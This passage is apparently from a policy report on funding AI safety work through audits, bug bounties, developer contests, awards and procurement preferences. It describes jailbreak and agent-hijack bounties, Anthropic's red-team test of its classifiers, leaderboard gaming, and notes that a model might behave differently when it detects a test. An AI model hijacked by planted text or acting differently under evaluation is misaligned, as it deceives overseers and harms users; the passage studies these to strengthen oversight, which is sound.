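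Liability protection makes these safeguards more important. If a certificate lowers a developer's chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit from 20 to 10 percent, it is worth $50 million to the developer, about 50 times the price of a moderate audit. The developer would gladly pay extra for a verifier that was sure to approve it, and injured people would lose what the developer gained.

California's legislators reduced this temptation when they removed the presumption of reasonable care from SB 813. Without that presumption, an injured person can more easily argue in court that the auditor was lenient or examined the wrong model. A weak audit should therefore be worth less to a developer than a thorough one, provided that the injured person's lawyers can find out how the auditor worked.

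### Auditing arrangements in late 2026

In September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check those controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

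Under the auditor clause in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A developer with a weak filter could therefore pass if the filter worked as designed. A funder using such an audit as evidence for a reward would also need to know whether the controls were strong enough.

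The accord is not legally binding. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, it sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, and does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the companies will meet regularly to develop standards, so the developers may end up writing the rules for their own audits. The accord's text does say it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later.

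Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep its promise by hiring the firm that designed its controls instead of a rigorous outsider. Desai's company sells AI audits and would benefit from the accreditation rules she recommends, but the accord does leave this gap. She also wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start and to state in each report what they did not examine.

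State law may eventually fill part of the gap. California's SB 813 addresses the legal weight of an audit in court, while Assembly member Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would regulate auditors. The 2025 version of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Such a register would help a funder exclude auditors with a bad record, but it would not change who pays them.

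Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators goes further than the accord requires. Evaluators who stay for months could see how managers make decisions and notice changes that a three-week visit would miss. But they would also get to know the people they were judging. Duflo and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who become deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. A funder that relied on embedded evaluators could rotate them and have someone outside the company recheck a sample of their work.

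An evaluator that refuses the developer's money can still depend on the developer for access to its models. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may soften their conclusions to keep such access, because developers take part voluntarily and can largely dictate the terms. A funder could remove much of this pressure by withholding the reward from any developer that shuts out an evaluator without a good reason.

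Auditors also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a safety and security document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, and that OpenAI had also objected to a memo he sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. Outsiders cannot determine which account is right, but other employees might reasonably hesitate to speak to an auditor after such a case. A funder could require the developer to waive confidentiality for those conversations and let employees speak without a manager present.

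### Who should pay

A funder has four main ways to pay for audits.

| Who pays | Who usually chooses the auditor | Main pressure on the auditor | Main practical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | To keep the client | Developers can shop for leniency |
| All developers, through a levy | Whoever runs the pool | To please the pool's managers | Developers may lobby to control the pool |
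| The government | A public agency | To suit the politics of the day | Budget cuts, and salaries below the industry's |
| Donors | The donor or the evaluator | To keep access to models and the donor's support | Developers can refuse to cooperate |

Having the developer pay the auditor is the easiest system to start because it needs no new institution. US defence contractors already pay accredited assessors to check their cybersecurity. But the same system produced the false pollution reports and inflated credit ratings. If a funder has to accept it, the funder should at least choose the auditor, make sure her fee is fixed in advance, and receive her full report directly.

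The Gujarat experiment supports paying auditors from a common pool, but it does not show that a levy on the audited companies would work, because the researchers raised the money themselves. Companies that paid a levy would have a reason to seek influence over the fees and the choice of auditors, so the funder should collect the money and run the draw for auditors without giving the companies a say in either.

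A public budget avoids that problem and can support a serious organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, while METR has 21 to 50 staff. But a government that wants to attract AI companies may not welcome harsh reports about them, and it can cut the institute's budget. Donors are freer to support unpopular work, but they may have strong views about AI or own shares in a developer. They also cannot compel a company to open its files.

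Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers could pay for the audit, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. An insurer therefore has good reason to want an accurate audit, but only for losses that its policy covers. A catastrophe could cost far more than any insurer has promised to pay.

For a safety credit, the simplest way to fund an audit pool would probably be a charge on each claim. Suppose that 12 developers each claim $25 million in credit, for a total of $300 million. Moderate audits of all 12 would cost about $12 million, and having a second examiner repeat a fifth of the work would add $2.4 million. A 5 percent charge would cover both by raising $15 million. It would reduce a credit of 25 cents per dollar of safety spending to 23.75 cents, which should not deter many honest developers. The funder should collect the charge when a developer files its claim.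 If the money came only from approved credits, auditors would shrink the pool that pays them whenever they rejected a claim.

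## Running bounties and prizes

Audits are expensive partly because the auditor has to search for problems that the developer may want to hide. Under a bounty, the person who finds a problem has to prove it. Suppose a funder offers $50,000 to anyone who can make a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. A claimant submits the exact prompts, an examiner enters them into the same model, and the funder pays if the model gives the forbidden answer. The funder doesn't have to know what the claimant's work cost, what it was for, or whether the claimant would have done it anyway, the questions that make a subsidy hard to check.

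But the examiner has confirmed only that the model has a flaw. A developer seeking a reward for safety has to show that serious flaws are rare, and a bounty provides much weaker evidence of that.

### From scope to disclosure

A bounty starts with its scope, which lists the products, model versions and kinds of harm it covers. For example, the safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers attacker-planted text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. The funder also needs a severity scale, so people know roughly what a finding is worth. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards) according to how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are. It decides payments at its own discretion using an internal scale, so a tester can't predict the payment or easily dispute it.

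The tester then submits a report with steps for reproducing the attack. Anthropic's separate bounty for security holes pays nothing if a report is too vague to reproduce. Reproduction is harder with AI models than with ordinary software because the same prompt can produce different answers. OpenAI therefore requires a hijack to work at least half the time. If an examiner makes ten attempts and requires five successes, a hijack that really works 40 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of qualifying. With 40 attempts and 20 required successes, the chance falls to about 13 percent. The examiner should test a saved copy of the model, or the developer could fix the flaw and then say the attack doesn't work.

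The next step is to check for duplicates, because bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. A developer can avoid paying by falsely claiming that it already knew about the flaw. To prevent this, the developer could give an independent party a list of known flaws before testing begins.

After payment, the developer fixes the flaw and may publish it, though jailbreaks usually remain secret. For confirmed software vulnerabilities, OpenAI reserves a public identification number, lists the flaw on a disclosure page and credits the finder on request.

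### What OpenAI and Anthropic pay for

OpenAI raised its rewards for security holes in November 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoint of the reward range more than quadrupled on average for medium, high and critical flaws. The $172,000 figure is an illustration, not a sum anyone has received, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. OpenAI's safety bounty pays much less, at most $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

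OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden questions. OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent in July and doubled the reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) has similar terms.

| Bounty | What earns the highest reward | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | An exceptional software flaw | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses |
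| OpenAI, safety | A severe, repeatable way to abuse a product | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 |

OpenAI's top base reward for software flaws is 13 times its top base reward for ways to abuse AI agents, so someone able to find either has a strong financial reason to look for software flaws. Rewards for jailbreaks have been rising, however. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an earlier round.

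Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives unusually detailed results from a test of filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype, and 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. None found a single method that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened an improved version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak and another was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including two awards it had not promised.

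All four successes came on the last two days, so Anthropic would have reported none if it had stopped the test after five days. It announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have encouraged people to try harder, but they had also had more time to learn by then.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

A bounty gives its participants permission to attack a model. Researchers who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, wrote that leading developers' terms of service prohibited safety research. They also wrote that researchers may fear two federal laws, which prohibit unauthorised access to computers and breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. As a result, much of the research came from groups directly connected to the companies they were assessing.

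Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to protect researchers who act in good faith. Congress had limited the Pentagon's bounty for AI models to security vulnerabilities, and they wanted it to cover unsafe behaviour too. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter calling for similar legal protection.

The US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for this research in October 2024. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover a researcher who asks a chatbot about weapons.

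Developers reasonably object to broad protection because a researcher and an attacker may send the same prompts. Klyman and colleagues answer that protection would apply only to people who follow strict rules, and that foreign adversaries will look for the flaws anyway. Klyman and colleagues also say that safety testing adds no risk, which overstates the case. A researcher who obtains working instructions for a weapon has created a dangerous document, and publishing her method before the developer fixes the flaw would help others do the same. Rules could require her to register her account, report the flaw privately before publishing, and delete the model's answers.

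Several companies told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies unless the government made them. A funder could give developers a financial reason to change by rewarding only those that promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow such rules.

### How bounties go wrong

A developer can make its bounty's scope so narrow that most flaws don't count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one desktop product. To win the $25,000 prize, a tester had to be the first to find a single prompt that produced answers to all five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had required ten answers, so a funder couldn't tell from the number of winners whether safeguards had improved.

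OpenAI's public safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, and its 50 percent rule excludes hijacks that work only occasionally. If 1,000 agents read a web page containing a hijack that works 5 percent of the time, the attacker would still control about 50 of them.

Too wide a scope attracts trivial or false reports. The open-source project curl, which makes a common data-transfer tool, ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving many unreliable reports, some generated with AI, according to Clubic. If a project receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 are real, and spends two hours checking each one, the checking takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of an engineer's time. OpenAI pays a 15 percent bonus for a reproducible demonstration. A funder could also ask for a small deposit and return it for any serious report.

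A developer rewarded for the number of flaws it pays for could approve trivial findings or count one flaw as several. OpenAI rejects jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find online, and a funder should reject them too.

Secrecy agreements make results hard to check. Participants in Anthropic's bounty may say publicly that it exists and that they took part, but they need permission to disclose anything else, even a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's agreement for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty covers all prompts, answers and findings. If a company wrongly decides that a jailbreak doesn't qualify, the tester can't make the dispute public. Secrecy is justified for methods that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it isn't needed for the number of testers, the hours they spent or how many reports the company rejected.

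A company may then cite its bounty as evidence that its model is safe. Anthropic mentioned its bounty when it wrote that its first filters "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks. Anthropic had published the hours and the later failure, so readers could judge the claim. But the closed test was weak evidence, because finding no universal jailbreaks in 3,000 hours could easily have been luck. At the public test's rate of one every 3,700 hours, testers would have a 44 percent chance of finding none in that time. This estimate is rough, since the rate comes from a single success and the two tests used different filters and questions.

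The prototype also refused too many harmless questions. A filter that does this is easier to defend, so a bounty's results should include the refusal rate on ordinary questions.

### Three reasons for a small number of reports

Three developers could each run a bounty for a year and receive three valid reports for different reasons. One may have a safe model, another may pay too little to attract skilled testers, and the third may have excluded most of its products from the bounty.

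| | Safe model | Low pay | Narrow scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum reward | $50,000 | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Hours of testing | 6,000 | 150 | 6,000 |
| Hours per valid report | 2,000 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Planted flaws found | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of customer use in scope | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| Reports rejected as out of scope | 4 | 2 | 70 |

An examiner can identify the low-paying developer from the hours testers spent per report, because its testers needed only 50 hours to find each flaw. The examiner can also secretly add flaws to a test copy of the model. If testers find only one in ten of these planted flaws, they have probably missed most of the real ones too.

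Neither figure shows how narrow the scope was, because the testers worked hard on the small part they were allowed to attack. To detect this, the funder needs to know what share of customer use was in scope and how many reports were rejected. It could also pay for a few hundred hours of testing on the excluded products.

Duplicate reports can help the funder estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose one group of testers finds 12 flaws and a separate group finds 10, including six that the first group also found. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so its 10 flaws are probably about half of the total, which suggests there are 20. The groups found 16 different flaws between them, leaving about four. The number remaining is likely to be higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones.

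The total number of reports is hard to interpret without these other figures. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that OpenAI rewarded 209 submissions between April 2023 and March 2025, but that number doesn't show whether OpenAI's software was secure. The pay rise in November 2026 could provide better evidence. If valid reports increase sharply while the products stay much the same, low pay had probably left flaws undiscovered.

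Some companies already publish more informative figures about other security work. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. It reports how many suspected flaws Claude has flagged and the true positive rate, which is the share that prove to be real.

Testers paid only for finding flaws have little reason to keep examining a safe model. A funder that wants evidence of safety should therefore also pay some testers by the hour. At $100 an hour, 3,000 hours of testing would cost $300,000. The funder could then pay the developer $5 million if its safeguards withstood the testing.

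Because the developer has $5 million at stake, it could offer a successful tester more than the bounty to keep quiet. The funder could reduce this risk by using several separate teams of testers, and by requiring the developer to return the money if anyone later showed that an attack had worked during the test.

### A contest between developers

A funder can also pay developers for being safer than their rivals. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes a contest based on an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid whether it wins or not. A developer's bid is the money it spends on making its model comply with safety rules.

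The regulator first sets a minimum score, and each developer decides how much to spend before submitting its model. The regulator bans models that score below the minimum and pairs the others at random. Both developers in a pair may release their models, but only the one with the safer model receives a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

With only a minimum score, a developer gains nothing by spending more than it needs to pass. The premium changes this. Let p be the cost of reaching the minimum, v the value of the premium to a developer, and F(v) the share of rivals that value it less. The developer's best level of spending is

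p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz.

Suppose reaching the minimum costs $40 million, and developers value the premium at anywhere from nothing to $20 million, with every value in that range equally likely. A developer that values it at $10 million spends $42.5 million and wins half the time, while one that values it at $20 million spends $50 million and almost always wins.

The premium can also lead more developers to take part. If releasing a model is worth only $35 million to a developer, it won't spend $40 million to reach the minimum. But if it values the premium at $20 million, it can spend $50 million, win the premium, and come out $5 million ahead.

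Bornstein and colleagues report that their contest raises compliance by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent, compared with a minimum score alone. These figures come from calculations and simulations with hypothetical developers. The 20 percent measures spending on compliance, so safety could improve by less. If safety grew with the square root of spending, 20 percent more spending would raise it by about 10 percent. Higher participation also means developers release more models, which may not make the public safer.

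The model assumes that the developer's test data and the regulator's come from the same distribution, meaning they contain the same mix of easy and hard cases. Bornstein and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to widely used public datasets. But when developers know the dataset, they can train their AI models to do well on it.

If the regulator uses secret questions that differ from the developer's own, the developer can't be sure what score it will get. If its score could differ from its own estimate by a standard deviation of three points, it would have to aim about five points above the minimum to have a 95 percent chance of passing. This would encourage extra safety work, but some developers would win or lose by luck. Bornstein and colleagues leave this problem to future work and suggest that developers could share their data with the regulator. Developers would then have a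 reason to contribute the cases their models handle best.

The other main assumption is that compliance always rises with spending. Bornstein and colleagues tested it by training image classifiers to identify a person's gender and measuring how much their error rates differed between racial groups. As they increased the minority group's share of the training data from 5 to 50 percent, the average gap fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is good evidence that buying more balanced data can make one kind of classifier fairer, but it doesn't show that a developer can buy protection against catastrophic misuse in the same way, since safety research can fail however much it costs.

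Spending can also raise a safety score for the wrong reason. Bornstein and colleagues support their assumption partly with evidence that larger models resist some attacks better. In a contest that scores resistance to such attacks, a developer could win the premium by training a larger model, which might be more dangerous in other ways.

Random pairing adds more luck. Among 12 developers, the second safest has a one-in-eleven chance of being paired with the safest and losing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest repeating the draw many times or dividing the premium by rank. Either would be fairer and cost the regulator almost nothing.

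### Awards and leaderboards

Arbel argues that prestige can motivate developers too, and that they can't reliably fake it. One of his examples is the Voluntary Protection Programs of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Sites that meet the standards receive a flag and a place on a public list, and he cites injury rates there about 50 percent below industry averages.

Much of that difference could come from how OSHA chooses the sites, because a site generally needs an injury rate below its industry's average to get the highest award. Suppose half of an industry's factories have two injuries a year per 100 workers and the other half have six, so the average is four. If OSHA admits only the safer half, the programme's members will have an injury rate 50 percent below average even if the programme prevents no injuries.

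In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that OSHA's controls did not ensure that only qualified sites took part. Some members had injury rates above their industry's average. OSHA's files lacked records of what its staff had done after workers died at member sites, and the agency had not set goals for judging whether the programme worked. Members are also exempt from routine inspections, so OSHA has fewer chances to notice when a site no longer deserves its flag. These findings show that companies can keep prestige they haven't earned, though they don't prove that the programme fails to prevent injuries.

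Arbel's other example is the Baldrige award, which the US government created in 1987 to encourage better management and which carries no cash prize. He cites a 2011 study by the economists Albert Link and John Scott, who surveyed organisations that had applied for the award and estimated benefits of $820 for every dollar of cost. Applicants who found the process useful were probably more likely to reply, and their answers can't show how well they would have done without it.

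The award's checks on applicants are more convincing than the figure given for its benefits. Outside examiners read each application and visit the finalists, so a company needs more than a good written report to win. But they judge how a company is run, which doesn't guarantee good results. The Wallace Company, a Texas pipe distributor, won in 1990 and filed for bankruptcy about two years later.

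Arbel also proposes a public leaderboard of safety achievements. AI developers have already found ways to inflate their leaderboard rankings. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. Singh and colleagues later reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. If 27 versions are equally good and luck moves their scores by a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

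Arbel's claim is more convincing for achievements that other people can reproduce. He wants his leaderboard to record who first solves recognised safety problems, and he would require winners of his proposed presidential medal to publish some of their safety practices or tools. If a developer claims a new way to detect deception in a model, two outside teams could try it on other models before the judges award a medal. With about three medals a year, the judges would have time to wait for the results.

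## Giving preference in public procurement

Public buyers can also reward safety work by favouring careful vendors when they award contracts. A vendor here is any company that sells an AI system to the government, whether it developed the underlying model or built a product on someone else's. The reward doesn't appear in a budget, but the buyer pays more or gets a worse product whenever it passes over a cheaper or better bid.

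Governments can give preference in three ways. They can set an entry requirement, which excludes every bidder that doesn't meet it. They can award points for safety, which count towards a bidder's total score along with price and quality. They can also give a price advantage, which adjusts prices during the comparison so that the preferred bid looks cheaper relative to the others. In some competitions, for example, American agencies add 10 percent to large companies' prices when comparing them with bids from small firms in disadvantaged areas.

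Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant for its benefits caseworkers. It scores bids out of 100, with 50 points for price, 40 for quality and 10 for safety. The lowest bidder gets all 50 price points, and higher bidders get proportionally fewer. Bidder A reports that outside testers sometimes got past its system's safeguards. Nobody checks Bidder B's claim that its system "meets the highest safety standards".

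| | Bidder A | Bidder B, as scored | Bidder B, if someone had checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $18m | $20m | $20m |
| Points for price | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Points for quality | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Points for safety | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 85 | 86 | 81 |

Bidder B wins, and the agency pays $2 million more for a safety advantage that doesn't exist. Ten points out of 100 can decide the award because serious bidders are often close on the other 90. Under this formula, a bidder that has all ten safety points and charges $22.5 million ties with an otherwise equal bidder that has none and charges $18 million. Bidder A would have won if it had made the same empty statement. If every bidder makes it, they all get ten points, and safety no longer affects the award.

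The false statement would also have worked under the other two forms of preference. With a 10 percent price advantage, officials would have treated B's bid as $18 million, equal to A's, and B would have won on its extra point for quality. An entry requirement could have excluded A, leaving B free to charge more.

### Defence contractors that scored themselves

The closest precedent for a safety preference is the way the US Department of Defense checks its contractors' cybersecurity. Since 2016, it has required companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

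Contractors score themselves. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, down to a minimum of −203. It then enters its score in a government database.

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company didn't correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it.

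The scale spans 313 points. MORSECORP reported losing 6 of them, about 2 percent, while the consultant found that it should have lost 252, about 81 percent. The company admitted these facts when it settled the case in 2025, but did not admit knowing in January 2021 that its score of 104 was wrong. The whistleblower who sued under the False Claims Act received $851,000 of the $4.6 million settlement.

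*For Better or MORSE* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls this the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider found a lower one. A contractor that hires a consultant may therefore end up with written evidence against itself, so one that doubts its score might prefer not to hire one. A buyer can prevent this by requiring an outside assessment.

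The Justice Department announced an initiative against cybersecurity fraud in 2021, and MORSECORP's settlement was its ninth. The largest before it were two $11 million settlements, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). In November 2026, ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million over allegations that included inaccurate security assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not identify any specific cyberattack or data breach. A contractor can therefore face a large bill for a false statement even if nobody has exploited the weakness.

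Nobody knows how many contractors overstate their scores. But the Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies, and nine settlements in less than four years would not worry many of them. Penalties this rare are a weak substitute for checking scores before awarding contracts.

### Why the Pentagon went back to self-assessment

In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors weren't consistently protecting sensitive information. The next year, the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an entry requirement with five levels. It cut the levels to three after complaints about complexity and cost, and began phasing in the requirement in November 2025.

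| Level | Information at stake | Security requirements | Planned check | Check required in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | The same |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified | 110 | Self-assessment every three years, or certification by an outside assessor if the information relates to defence | Self-assessment only |
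| 3 | Sensitive information that needs extra protection | 110, plus 24 more | Assessment by the Pentagon's own staff every three years | None under the scheme |

Companies at every level also had to affirm each year that they still met the requirements. Outside certification was due to become a general condition of relevant contracts on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended that phase on 13 July. Self-attestation is now the main check, though the government still carries out some assessments itself.

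Cost was the main official reason. A memo quoted in Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) describes the burdens on contractors as "significant and often prohibitive". The available figures measure different things:

- The Pentagon estimated in 2021 that an assessment would cost from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on its type.
- The head of a five-person company told Congress that he had received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay the assessor and fix any faults, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.
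- The Small Business Administration put the cost of compliance at nearly $600,000 for some companies.

Much of the larger sums goes to security that contractors were already required to provide. An honest assessment will therefore look very expensive for a company that never installed the controls it claimed to have.

The Pentagon also had too few assessors. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, but only 92 organisations could grant it in December 2025 (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). To certify every contractor once every three years, each organisation would have had to complete about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. By May 2026, there were 103 organisations. An industry executive quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) estimated that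 only about 1 percent of the companies that needed the certificate had one.

GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials told GAO they could grant waivers, but frequent waivers would have undermined the scheme's purpose.

The suspension divided the industry. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) supported it. The coalition's members sold the government over $170 billion of goods and services in the 2025 fiscal year. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in their work, argued that self-assessment had already failed. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within government, reported that the Pentagon asked companies how it could make better use of self-attestation. The Pentagon received over 1,100 responses, and its chief information officer said that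 more than half supported the suspension (SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026)).

The responses seem to give less support to the official reason. *CMMC Pause*, an account of press reports by the security company Hive Systems, describes internal summaries of 997 responses. Companies often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the cost of outside assessors, but removing them would not reduce the other costs unless companies then neglected their security.

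A Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The changes included clearer marking of sensitive information and perhaps a narrower restart of outside certification, but the Pentagon had not approved a restart.

Some private buyers have kept the stricter rule. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a survey in which only 23.3 percent of main contractors said they were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers, while 39.5 percent were undecided. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, and companies that value certification may have been more likely to reply.

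For AI, the shortage of assessors should be less severe at first because only a dozen or so companies develop the most advanced models. The shortage would return if the government required a separate certificate from each of the thousands of vendors that build products on those models. Assessors would also have a harder task, because no list comparable to the 110 requirements for defence contractors defines a safe AI model in terms they can check as easily as whether a contractor requires a second password.

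### Energy Star and the petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, a US government label for efficient products, tied several rewards to the same unchecked claim. By 2010, federal agencies generally had to buy products with the label or a similar designation. Households could get rebates for labelled appliances, and products that met the label's standards often qualified for tax credits.

For GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators invented four manufacturers and submitted 20 nonexistent products for approval. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended. One approved product was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a heat pump supposedly more efficient than any on the programme's list. A computer monitor was approved within 30 minutes. Real companies asked to buy products from two of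 the invented manufacturers.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. The check worked for two of them because the programme had chosen the firm that had to carry it out. The investigators got around the check for an air cleaner by certifying that the product met an ozone safety standard.

Officials replied that they tested some products after sale and that manufacturers reported one another's false claims. GAO's investigation showed how easily a company could lie, but it did not test those checks or measure how many companies lied. Earlier official reviews had also found the checks inadequate, and included a warning that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Buyers of AI face a similar problem if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

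The agencies then overhauled the programme, as Wendt reported in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed test results from a recognised laboratory and approval from an outside certification body before using the label. The certification bodies also retest a sample of labelled products every year, including some bought from shops.

These rules make GAO's trick much harder, because a laboratory needs a real product to test. Some weaknesses remain, since manufacturers pay the certification bodies and some can test products in their own laboratories under supervision. The retests matter because a manufacturer could otherwise submit an unusually good sample and sell a worse product.

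An AI buyer can copy the retests by testing the model through the account its staff will use. But a refrigerator's electricity use is a single number measured by an agreed method. Compulsory laboratory testing would work as well for AI as for refrigerators only where similar methods exist, such as for counting how often a customer-service assistant reveals private data.

### What public buyers ask of AI vendors

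Under most current rules for buying AI, vendors provide promises and documents. The main US federal guidance is M-25-22, a memo that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to forbid vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Under the memo, contracts should also let the agency monitor the system and should require the vendor to give notice before adding new AI features.

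A second memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It implements President Trump's order that federal language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must obtain basic documents about a model, such as its usage policy and a model card, which summarises how the model works and its limits. They can also ask for the vendor's own evaluation results.

California requires bidders to disclose their use of generative AI and complete a factsheet about it. In March 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to propose new "certifications" in which vendors would describe their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. Vendors would write these statements themselves, so the certifications would be self-attestations.

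Britain's procurement notice PPN 017 gives officials optional questions to ask bidders about their use of AI. The European Union's model contract clauses, updated in March 2025, are also voluntary. The version for high-risk systems is more demanding and covers risk management, technical documents, activity logs and audits.

| Requirement | Kind of evidence | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
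| US: no training on agency data without consent | Self-attestation, as a contract promise | Whether the vendor keeps the promise |
| US: usage policy, model card and user guidance | Document | Whether the contents are accurate |
| US: monitoring by the agency | Test, if the agency has the skill to run one | Dangers the agency doesn't think to test |
| US: FedRAMP approval for cloud services | Certification | How the model behaves |
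| California: disclosure and factsheet | Self-attestation and document | Whether the answers are true |
| California: proposed statements on safeguards | Self-attestation | Whether the safeguards work |
| Britain: optional questions on AI use | Self-attestation | Anything the official doesn't ask |
| EU clauses: risk management, technical documents and logs | Document | Whether they match the system in use |
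| EU clauses: audit rights | Test, if the buyer uses them | Problems outside the audit |

FedRAMP, the government's approval programme for cloud services, is the clearest case of certification here because it usually relies on an outside assessor's report. But it covers only the security of government data, so a vendor could pass with a model that readily helps users plan a crime.

Documents are still worth collecting. A dated model card gives the buyer something specific to test, and a vendor that put a false number in it can't easily claim a misunderstanding. But if officials award points for a card without anyone checking its contents, they will reward good writing.

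### What the AI Safety Charter would add

Arbel's proposed AI Safety Charter would go beyond these rules. It would offer developers purchasing priority, faster clearances, access to government data and simpler regulatory compliance. Arbel doesn't say what evidence of "safety leadership" would earn these benefits.

A developer that could lose all four benefits at once would have a strong reason to keep its promises, and the government could withdraw the benefits without having to recover any money. But a developer whose false claim was accepted would also gain all four. The charter would repeat Energy Star's mistake, with a more valuable label, if developers could qualify by submitting a policy and a signed statement.

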